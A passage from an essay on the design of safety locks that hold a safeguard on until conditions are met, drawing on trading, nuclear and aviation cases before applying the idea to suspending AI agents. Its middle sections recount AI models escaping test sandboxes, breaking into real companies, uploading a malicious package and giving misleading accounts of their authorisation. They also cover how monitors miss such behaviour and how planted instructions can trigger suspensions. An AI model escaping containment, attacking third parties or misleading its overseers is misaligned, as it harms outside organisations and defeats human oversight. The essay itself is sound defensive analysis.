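Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94 percent of the order. The trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. By then, the sales had coincided with a fall of about 4 percent in a European share index. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks let so much through because London had no hard limit on a basket's total value and the limit for each stock was too high. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on basket value since 2013. The limit for each stock was $2 billion, but the 349 stocks in the mistaken order averaged about $1.3 billion each, so an order of average size could pass. Citigroup later lowered this limit to $250 million, which would have blocked an order of that size. The intended orders averaged only about $170,000 per stock, so the new limit still left plenty of room for them.

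Citigroup also had people who could release suspended orders, but that team had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader placed the order. The replacements did not escalate any of the 284 alerts they received. This did little harm where the system had already suspended an order, because the order stayed suspended, but trading continued where the system had only sent an alert. If the people responsible may be absent, a safeguard should hold the action until they respond, provided the system can wait safely.

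### A pause that ends by itself

People sometimes have a good reason to interrupt a safeguard briefly. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of automatic brakes in lorries. A car joining the motorway may pull in close in front of a lorry and make it brake unnecessarily. Some drivers therefore switch the system off near junctions and then forget to switch it back on.

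Herrmann proposes a button that pauses the braking safeguard for a set time. The safeguard then turns back on automatically, and a signal tells the driver. Unlike a timed lock, which makes people wait before they can override the safeguard, the button limits how long the override lasts. This would prevent drivers from forgetting to turn the safeguard back on, but a crash could still happen during the pause. The button therefore wouldn't suit a safeguard such as emergency injection, where a few minutes without water may be the mistake the lock is meant to prevent.

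Automatic resumption can be dangerous too. On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS kept resuming after the pilots had countered it, even though the sensor reading was still false. A pause should therefore end automatically only if a false actuation at that moment would do little harm, or if the person can easily extend the pause.

### When people defeat the lock

A lock that gets in the way of ordinary work gives people a reason to defeat it. HVBG, the federation of German accident insurers, estimated in 2006 that workers had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. An operator who has to clear a jam or adjust a tool may find that the machine won't move with its guard open, and fool the guard's sensor with a spare magnet. A stronger sensor makes this harder but doesn't help the operator clear the jam. Operators have much less reason to bypass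 the guard if the machine has a separate setting that runs it slowly with the guard open for as long as someone holds a button.

Before the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986, operators disabled some of the reactor's safety systems. On 25 April, they shut off the emergency core cooling system, as the plan for a turbine test required. They also blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped, so that they could repeat the test if necessary. The first international account treated these steps as serious violations, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised it in 1992. They concluded that the plant's rules had allowed some of the steps, including blocking the turbine signal at low power, and that the lack of emergency cooling had not affected the accident.

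The advisers put more weight on the reactor's design. Its control rods could briefly increase the power as they entered the core, so an earlier automatic shutdown might not have saved it. The operators broke an important rule about how many control rods had to remain in the core, but no automatic safeguard enforced it. The design and procedures at Chernobyl provided ways to switch off the protections, so nobody had to break a lock to do it. Locking a safeguard only after it starts leaves the same gap, because people can still switch it off beforehand, as the bypass at Crystal River showed.

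Bypasses can also become routine without anyone breaking a rule. At the start of the COVID pandemic, when markets were unusually volatile, Citigroup staff loosened the control that suspended live orders and did not review whether the new level was effective. Each bypass or loosened setting should therefore have an owner and an expiry date. If people keep asking for the same exception, the designer should change the safeguard. Herrmann suggests the same for lorry drivers who press the pause button at every junction.

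Reviewing the log can reveal these problems before they cause an accident. If most resets come within seconds of the timer running out, people are probably waiting for the lock to end instead of checking the evidence. If the second person nearly always approves a release within ten seconds, only one person is making the decision. A form that suddenly contains many identical values may mean staff have found an entry that avoids the block. An absence of attempted overrides may also indicate a problem, because people may have found a way around the lock that the log doesn't record.

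### When the release sensor fails

A lock that depends on a measurement can stay shut because of a faulty sensor, or open while the danger is still there. Adding a second sensor reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Suppose each sensor wrongly reads "safe" in 1 dangerous case in 100, and wrongly reads "unsafe" in 1 safe case in 100. If the sensors fail independently, the results are:

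| Release condition | Opens during danger | Stays shut when it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads "safe" | 100 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |
| Both of two sensors read "safe" | 1 in 10,000 | 199 in 10,000 |
| Either of two sensors reads "safe" | 199 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least two of three sensors read "safe" | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

The designer should choose the conditions that release a lock according to whether releasing it wrongly or keeping it on wrongly does more harm. The AP1000 has a device that blocks its valves from releasing the reactor's pressure by mistake. If the release is needed, the tanks that supply water to the core should be draining, so the block clears when the sensor on either of the two tanks shows that it is draining. Operators can also clear the block from the control room. These alternatives make it unlikely that one broken sensor will prevent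 a pressure release that the core needs.

It is optimistic to assume that sensors will fail independently. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar values after take-off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by pulling back on the stick. The crew later disabled the automatic protection by switching off one of the units that supplied its data. A lock needs a similar emergency release that doesn't rely on the same sensors, and people need to know how to use it.

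### Testing the lock

The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its trading systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. A lock needs the same kind of end-to-end test. The following tests cover the failures most likely to matter:

1. **Try to cancel.** While the lock is on, use every control that could stop or weaken the safeguard, including remote and maintenance controls. None should work.
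2. **Try to help.** Start the safeguard by hand, strengthen it and repair a simulated fault. All of these should work during the lock.
3. **Remove the danger signal for a second.** The safeguard should keep acting.
4. **Meet the release condition.** If the design calls for a manual reset, nothing should change until someone performs it, and the reset alone should not stop the equipment.
5. **Bring the danger back after a reset.** The safeguard should act again, or the display should make it obvious that people have to start it by hand.
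6. **Break the release sensors.** Make them read too high, too low and the same value continuously, and make two fail together. Check that people can use the emergency release before the safe state ends.
7. **Cut the power halfway through.** When the controller restarts, it should neither drop the lock nor restart the timer in a way that could keep people out indefinitely.
8. **Make the approver unreachable.** The lock should follow the plan for this case, and the backup person should receive everything needed to decide.
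9. **Trigger the safeguard falsely at the worst moment.** Leave it alone until the lock ends, then trigger it again immediately. The system should remain in a safe state throughout.
10. **Ask experienced staff to get around it.** Let them begin before the safeguard acts, and check whether the log records what they did.
11. **Give someone a realistic mistake to correct.** Mix it with the usual number of alerts, and see whether the person notices it before dismissing them.

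## Applying the method to the automatic suspension of AI agents

Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agent sessions a day, and each agent has a list of systems it may use. When an agent tries to reach any other system, a monitor suspends it, revokes its passwords and access keys, and alerts the engineer on call. Staff can resume the agent only after they have confirmed certain facts about what it did and at least 30 minutes have passed since someone opened the alert.

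The lock blocks every way of undoing the suspension, including starting a copy of the agent with the same instructions and files. Copying is easy to overlook because the copy has no suspension attached, but it may repeat what the original was suspended for.

Staff can still strengthen or repair the suspension, for example by suspending other agents or deleting an account the suspended agent created on another system. They can also save the logs, freeze the agent's files for investigators, and do the agent's work by hand or give it to a simpler program.

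AI companies already use similar safeguards, usually without the lock. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a long-running agent and alerts its user, who can review what happened and let the agent continue at once if the alarm was false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard for the company's own tests. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into types, blocks an agent's attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a test does little harm because the company can run it again, but ending a customer's task partway through could do more.

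### A correct alarm that staff dismissed

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The tests measured how well the models could attack software, so OpenAI ran them without some of their usual safeguards, but kept them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives the order of events.

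| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights on a server that supplied them with software packages |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After the server failed, staff found an unauthorised account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' access |
| 7 July | The tests resumed |
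| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through another weakness in the same software |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | After another alarm, OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The alarm on 27 June was correct, but it only informed people and did not suspend the test. If the tool had suspended the test, the same staff would probably have lifted the suspension, since they had investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision. A 30-minute timer would not have changed the staff's minds, just as a 20-minute timer would not have corrected the crew's mistake at Three Mile Island.

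A release condition based on facts might have worked better. The agents had already gained administrator rights by 27 June. If staff had needed to list every account and key the agents held before letting the test continue, they would have had a reason to look for those rights. This is easier to see in hindsight, and it assumes that staff would have searched the right server.

The restart on 7 July shows that fixing the known fault isn't enough. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, and agents found another the next day. Some people at OpenAI had known since late May that agents were using the server as a message board, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realise how significant this was. Agents later used a new message board to share 14 stolen Hugging Face credentials, so suspending the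 agent that found them would not have stopped the others from using them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator rights.

The company's release conditions could therefore be:

- Someone has listed every system and every other agent that the suspended agent reached, using logs that it could not edit.
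- Staff have replaced every password and key that the agent could have read or shared, as well as its own.
- Staff have closed the route it used, and a supervised attempt to get out again has failed.

Anthropic recommends an attempt like this before a test begins, in which the model itself tries to escape while people watch. The checks need not take long after a false alarm. If the logs show that the monitor blocked the agent's first attempt and that the agent reached nothing, there may be nothing to replace or close.

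OpenAI has since adopted a 30-minute rule of its own. Its most serious alarms now page staff day and night, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is sensible, but the agent may keep running while staff decide. OpenAI is also working on a way to automatically end tests when nobody responds.

An agent can do a lot in thirty minutes. OpenAI reports that its long-running model took only an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox and publish work on a public website, although its user had told it to post only to an internal channel.

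### Agents that mistook real systems for a test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

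In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models then misunderstood their situation in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It recognised that the real company was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it, less than an hour later.
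- An internal research model attacked a real company, then worked out that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it backed off only about 1 time in 20.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into systems belonging to third parties after it had tried to abandon the task and could not.

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so people would have had plenty of time to step in, but nobody was watching. A 30-minute lock would have interrupted a run only briefly. Unless someone had used that time to find the open internet connection, the model could have carried on afterwards with the same mistaken belief.

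An engineer could easily share that belief. All these runs were cybersecurity tests in which the model was supposed to attack something, so a log full of attacks would have looked normal. The important question was whether the addresses belonged to the test, which an engineer can check without deciding what the model believed.

### How often monitors are wrong

Some of the most detailed published error rates come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions that might be risky, so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. The classifier missed about nine (17 percent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate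 could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

A designer has to convert the false-alarm rate per action into a rate per session. If the classifier checks 25 actions in a session, and each has a 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996²⁵, or about 10 percent. With 200 actions it is about 55 percent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found at least one block in roughly 10 percent of its sessions, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

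Claude Code can tolerate this because a false block usually means only one retry for the agent. The agent sees the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the job. It has to stop and ask its user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A 30-minute lock after every block would be far more disruptive, so the company should reserve the lock for rarer and more serious signals, such as an attempt to reach a system outside the agent's list. The example assumes 10 false alarms in 10,000 sessions, a hundredth of the rate at which that team saw blocks.

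Missed cases are harder to count, because nobody may ever discover them. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in real use. Blockchain News reports that the monitor reviewed agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their completion, which was too late to suspend the agents. People can use such a monitor to learn what went wrong, but the lock needs one that acts while the agent is running.

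### How carefully people check agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on coding tasks, it replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

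The testers refused 137 (15 percent) of the 937 commands that the classifier caught, but only 6 (5 percent) of the 116 that it missed. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so a person is a weaker second check than the two error rates would suggest.

These figures probably overstate how often an engineer would wrongly resume a suspended agent. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and the dangerous command arrived among dozens of routine requests, whereas a suspension is rare and comes with an alarm. Claude Code's users also examine some decisions more closely than others, and they reject 39 percent of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

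Even so, specialists can dismiss correct alarms. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks its models practise on), human reviewers sometimes marked the flags as false alarms and left the environments in use.

Research on other kinds of algorithm supports a fairly high estimate for wrongful overrides. In a study of American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported in 2023 that 90 percent of the judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, while the other 10 percent did better. In hiring, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found in 2018 that managers who more often overrode the results of a job test hired people who left sooner.

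People can also trust a machine too much. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but less than half the time when it was wrong. An engineer who trusted the monitor this much would leave many mistaken suspensions in place, so a lock would prevent fewer useful corrections than the designer expects.

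None of these people were deciding whether to restart an agent, so the company can't take its figures from these studies. But the study of judges suggests measuring engineers individually. If a few of them reliably tell false alarms from real ones in staged suspensions, the company could put them in charge of approving releases.

### Asking the agent for an explanation

An engineer who finds a suspended agent will probably want to ask it why it acted as it did. The answer may be persuasive even if it is false. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The engineer is in a stronger position than someone listening to an appeal for money, but only if they check the agent's answer against the logs.

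An agent can mislead people without planning to. When Anthropic questioned the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 about its attack, the model replied every time that it had authorisation. Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that nobody outside would see the reply. The company should therefore check an agent's explanation against the logs, and not count it towards any release condition.

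### Calculating whether to lock

On an average day, 1 of the company's 10,000 sessions is harmful, and the monitor detects 90 percent of harmful sessions. It also raises 10 false alarms. That makes 10.9 suspensions a day, of which 0.9 are justified, so *p* is about 8 percent. The other inputs are also invented:

- Staff who are free to resume agents wrongly resume 20 percent of those whose suspension was justified (*c* = 0.2).
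- They rightly resume 90 percent of the others (*r* = 0.9).
- Wrongly resuming an agent causes an average loss of $500,000 (*H*).
- Leaving a harmless agent suspended until the lock ends costs $200 (*S*).

On average, the lock prevents about $8,300 of harm per suspension (0.083 × 0.2 × $500,000) and blocks about $165 of useful help (0.917 × 0.9 × $200). The company should therefore use the lock, even though more than 9 in 10 suspensions are false alarms.

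The benefit is $8,300 only if the lock stops every wrongful release. If the lock had only a timer, and 16 percent of staff still wrongly resumed the agent when it ran out, the benefit would fall to about $1,650. That would still justify a lock, but four fifths of the possible benefit depends on the release conditions.

The table shows how far each input could move, with the others unchanged, before the answer changes.

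| Input | In the example | The lock stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Justified suspensions that staff wrongly lift | 20% | Below 0.4% |
| Loss from wrongly resuming an agent | $500,000 | Below $10,000 |
| Loss from a false alarm that stays in force | $200 | Above $10,000 |
| False alarms | 10 a day | Above 500 a day |
| Harmful sessions | 1 a day | Below 1 in 50 days |

The table omits the share of false alarms that staff rightly lift because no value of it would change the answer. Even if staff lifted every one, the lock would block help worth only about $183 per suspension.

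The company could realistically exceed the limit of 500 false alarms. If it locked every session in which a classifier blocked something, and 10 percent of sessions had a block, it would lock 1,000 sessions a day. On an average day, at most one of those would be harmful, so the lock would do more harm than good.

The number of harmful sessions is the least certain input. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 test runs. At that rate, 10,000 sessions a day would include a harmful one every two or three days. Its wider search found 7 such runs in about 481 million transcripts, or one every 19 years at the same volume. The higher rate comes from tests in which models were supposed to attack things and ran without their usual safeguards. The lower rate comes from a huge mix of transcripts, many from training, and counts only the most serious incidents.

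The lock's break-even point of one harmful session in 50 days lies between these two rates. A company that tests models' hacking skills should therefore use the lock. A company whose agents mostly edit documents can't tell from these figures whether to use it, and should count its own less serious incidents before deciding. It could also reduce false alarms or limit the lock to agents that hold powerful access keys. Either change would lower the loss from false alarms, which would justify the lock even if harmful sessions were rarer.

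### When the agent runs a hospital's supplies

Suppose the agents order medicines and blood for hospitals, and a false suspension that lasts until the lock ends causes an average loss of $50,000. The lock still prevents about $8,300 of harm per suspension, but it now keeps staff from preventing about $41,000 in losses. The monitor can still suspend these agents, but staff should be able to resume them at once.

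Making a suspension less harmful would be better than giving up the lock. The hospital could keep a simple program that reorders whatever is running low, or a list of suppliers that staff can phone. If this reduced the loss from a false alarm to $3,000, the lock would block help worth about $2,500 and be worthwhile again. The fallback has to work without the agent's access keys, which the monitor will have revoked. Staff also need to practise using it, because a supplier list is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the hospital normally orders.

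### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Dunn's rule for stopping the pumps could rely on two instruments because water at a given pressure boils at the same temperature in every reactor. No measurement is as reliable a sign that an agent is safe, because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on its purpose.

A designer can sometimes have the safeguard check a fact instead of judging the agent's purpose. For example, an agent that uploads code may be doing its job or leaking secrets. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before it allows the upload. This works for leaks, but there may be no equivalent test for an agent that uses its permitted systems in a harmful way.

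An agent's behaviour also changes when a company replaces the model behind it, which may happen several times a year. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An error rate measured on the old model may be wrong for the new one, so a company should repeat the staged suspensions and recalculate the decision after every change of model or monitor. A nuclear plant, by contrast, can often rely on the same figures for years.

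Reactors have decades of recorded faults, but the NRC still had only 14 wrongful bypasses to study. For agents, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents, all in tests by the same outside partner. These incidents provide little evidence of how agents will fail in a hospital or a bank.

The safeguard may also be an AI model that makes the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitor reads a model's written reasoning and its actions. It flagged only about 1 percent of what Claude Mythos 5 did, because the reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

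Monitors sometimes do better when they can see an agent's reasoning. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. Claude Code's classifier, which never sees the agent's explanations, would have blocked 66 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. The company could run both kinds of monitor and let either one suspend an agent, but this would cause more false alarms.

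The check before release needs the same care. If a company uses one AI model to suspend an agent and a similar one to summarise the logs for the engineer, both models may make the same mistake. A plain record of which addresses the agent contacted is harder to interpret, but it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

### Setting off the lock on purpose

Unlike a burst pipe, people may deliberately try to fool a monitor. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or a file, hoping that an agent will read and obey them. They usually want the agent to steal something, but if the company has a lock, they may only want the agent to fail. For example, a hidden instruction to contact a forbidden address would trigger the suspension of every agent that followed it.

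A more accurate monitor doesn't solve this problem, because suspending an agent that obeys an attacker is the correct response. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have the same weakness, since anyone who knows the username can lock out the owner.

Tests of resistance to hidden instructions don't measure the risk that someone will trigger the lock on purpose. Anthropic commissioned an evaluation in which none of 720 attempts caused serious harm through three of its models running in auto mode. But that test counts an attempt as a failed attack if the monitor blocks it, even though a block is the result that someone trying to trigger the lock would want.

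Deliberate triggering can greatly increase the loss from a suspension. One suspended ordering agent may cost $200, but 1,000 suspended at the same moment could stop the business. An attacker might also suspend the agents that guard the company's network just before breaking in. The company can limit the damage in several ways:

- The lock applies to one agent and its keys. Suspending a whole group requires a person's decision, unless the agents have been sharing keys or messages.
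- Staff may start a clean agent with new keys, as long as it doesn't read the material that preceded the suspension.
- If several agents are suspended after opening the same page, the monitor blocks the page and alerts the security team.
- Agents that defend the network have a fallback that outsiders can't reach.

The company should also estimate ordinary and deliberate false alarms separately. Past records can help predict a faulty monitor's errors, but an attacker may do nothing for a year and then trigger 1,000 suspensions in an hour. Limiting how many agents the lock can hold at once protects against this better than planning for the average number of false alarms, provided that agents above the limit resume only if a person approves.

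### Other AI safeguards

Many AI models refuse dangerous requests, and the user often can't override the refusal. Locking out the user makes sense for requests such as how to make a biological weapon, where a wrong answer could be catastrophic and a wrong refusal usually just delays a researcher. It suits cybersecurity less well, because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that, after the break-in, Hugging Face's investigators found that commercial models' safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers. So they used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers, to reconstruct about 17,600 events.

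OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access. Checking people's identities in advance is a better way to release a lock than asking them to argue against a refusal during an emergency. The case also shows that a lock on one model prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help from another.

A lock can restrict the agent without restricting the person. In Claude Code's auto mode, users can't approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To do so, they must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This prevents careless approvals but still lets users act deliberately, so it wouldn't help if the agent had convinced the user that the action was safe.

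A compute cut-off stops an AI system by taking away the processors it runs on. It is a good candidate for a lock when the processors are training a model, because developers regularly save their progress and can restart from the last saved version. The main loss is idle equipment. If 10,000 processors cost $2 an hour each, a false alarm costs $20,000 for every hour of the lock. Cutting off processors that serve customers is riskier, since those customers may include hospitals and emergency services. The cut-off should therefore apply to a particular model or job rather than a whole data centre.

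A delay before a model's release gives testers time to find problems they would miss in a hurried launch. Companies already delay some work voluntarily. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks to strengthen its systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first. These delays aren't lockouts, because the managers who impose them can also end them.

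A real lock on release would be easiest to justify when the developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Nobody can recall the weights once other people have copied them, while a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. A fixed waiting period would delay a safe model and might not be long enough for a dangerous one. Anthropic used conditions rather than a fixed period when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring of 2026. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and returned those to use only after someone had fixed them.

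## Checking the lock against law, responsibility and the demand for human control

A lock that passes the calculation may still be illegal, or may cause harm that nobody is held responsible for. It also has to satisfy people who believe humans must always be able to control a machine. The European Union (EU) has written a version of that demand into law.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, border control and running water supplies, and safety components of some regulated products. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must enable the people who oversee such a system to understand and monitor it, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Two further abilities matter most for a lock:

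- They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
- They can intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

Neither ability is absolute. Developers must provide them "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching oversight to how severe and how uncertain the risks are. Oversight's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risk, so a designer with good evidence that people would wrongly cancel a safeguard could argue that locking it serves that aim. The argument is weaker if a less restrictive design would protect people equally well.

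These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement was in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Most systems already on the market when the duties start will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Adding a lock to an older system might count as such a change.

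### Which locks conflict with it

No court has had to apply Article 14 to a lock, so this is one reading of the text. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sort job applications, a high-risk use.

| What staff can't do during the lock | Does it conflict with Article 14? |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Yes. They lose the ability to interrupt it |
| Reverse the agent's rejection of an applicant | Probably. They lose the ability to reverse its output |
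| Restart the agent after a suspension | Probably not. The agent has halted, and staff can sort the applications themselves |
| Lift a suspension by a monitor that is itself a high-risk AI system | Possibly. The suspension is the monitor's output |

The Omnibus defines a safety component partly by its purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A monitor that catches password theft at a software company would probably not be high-risk, but one that suspends an agent running a town's water supply might be. Staff would then need a way to reverse the monitor's decisions where that was proportionate. At a minimum, the designer should let them run the water supply by hand while the agent stays off.

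The halt must also be safe. If suspending a hospital's ordering agents leaves patients without blood, a lock that prolongs the suspension is unsafe, even though it keeps the agents stopped. A stop button for an AI system that ran emergency cooling pumps would have to transfer the pumps to another controller, not switch them off.

Under Article 14, when an AI system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control where it considers this check disproportionate. Lawmakers therefore accepted that a person can oversee a system properly without being free to act at once.

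The explanatory note on the *Recital 73* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for systems that, where appropriate, have built-in limits "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and respond to their human operator. It doesn't mention limits that the operator can't override, so a designer who wants such a limit has to rely on proportionality.

### Emergency stops and locked guards

Factory machines have needed rules on stopping and restarting for much longer than AI agents have. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode. Once someone presses it, the stop command must stay on until a person deliberately releases the stop. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only permit a restart.

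This resembles the reset on a reactor's safeguard, but it isn't a lockout, because a worker can release the button a second after pressing it. The regulation does require a lockout on some guards. If a worker could reach a blade before it stopped spinning, the guard must stay locked until the risk of injury has ended. The lock depends on the state of the machine, regardless of the worker's opinion.

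Because the guard could also trap someone inside, the regulation requires a design that prevents this or, if that is impossible, gives the trapped person a way to call for help. The designer of any lock could also ask whether it might leave people without help and, if so, how to prevent that or let them call for help.

AI-controlled machines will follow similar rules. The Omnibus moved them out of most of the AI Act, and the European Commission must add matching requirements, including those on human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The regulation already requires that people can correct machines that change their own behaviour at all times to keep them safe. A lock that blocked such a correction would be hard to defend.

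### When a car may ignore its driver

Vehicle rules depend on who is driving. The United Nations regulation on driver assistance starts from the principle that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". UN Regulation No. 152 requires that drivers be able to interrupt automatic emergency braking, for example by pressing the accelerator to the floor. A driver who sees that the obstacle is only a plastic bag can keep going.

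By contrast, UNECE, the UN body that oversees these regulations, describes automated lane keeping as a system "in primary control of the vehicle". The driver can normally take over by steering or braking, but Regulation No. 157 lets the car weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This lockout lasts only as long as the danger.

Regulators have accepted that a car may briefly override its driver when the system is already driving and the car's sensors can connect the driver's input with an imminent crash. An engineer's command to resume an AI agent is rarely such a clear sign of danger, so the vehicle rules offer little support for locking out engineers merely because a monitor's assessment differs from theirs.

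### The demand that people always stay in control

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

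A month later, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained this approach by comparing an advanced model to a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under someone else's influence, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

A lock on restarting satisfies both demands because people can still stop the agent at any time, whereas a lock that kept the agent running would violate both. A lock on restarting may also strengthen human control, since an agent that persuades an engineer to resume it still has to wait.

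Governments have been less precise. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026, China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. A designer can't tell from either remark whether a person must be able to reverse every automatic action immediately, or whether it is enough for people to set the rules.

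The strictest demand for human control comes from design research. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) write that "systems must always allow for user override". They argue that users are responsible for what the system does, so they must be able to take full control of it. They add that a machine can't reliably detect when its model of the world is wrong, so someone else has to. This fits Qantas flight 72, where the computers wrongly detected a stall.

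The main example Jalaeian and colleagues use is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its pilots had overrides, but flawed ones, so the crashes are good evidence for giving people an override that works. They are less informative about what happens when people use a working override wrongly. Jalaeian and colleagues drew their guidance from 120 articles, revised it after feedback from two groups of practitioners, and say it still needs testing in practice.

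Taken literally, their rule would also forbid the locked guard that machinery law requires around a spinning blade. A worker who wants to reach in early is a user, and the lock prevents them from overriding it. Few people would call this a loss of human control, probably because the worker can still stop the machine and only has to wait until the blade stops spinning.

Other specialists disagree about whether people should always take precedence over robots. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from standards and research and discussed their classification with five experts. The paper treats human override as the last layer of control when automatic safeguards fail. But some of the experts pointed out that a robot may have to take precedence over a person temporarily, especially when there is an error, uncertainty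 or little time.

### When a machine may refuse an order

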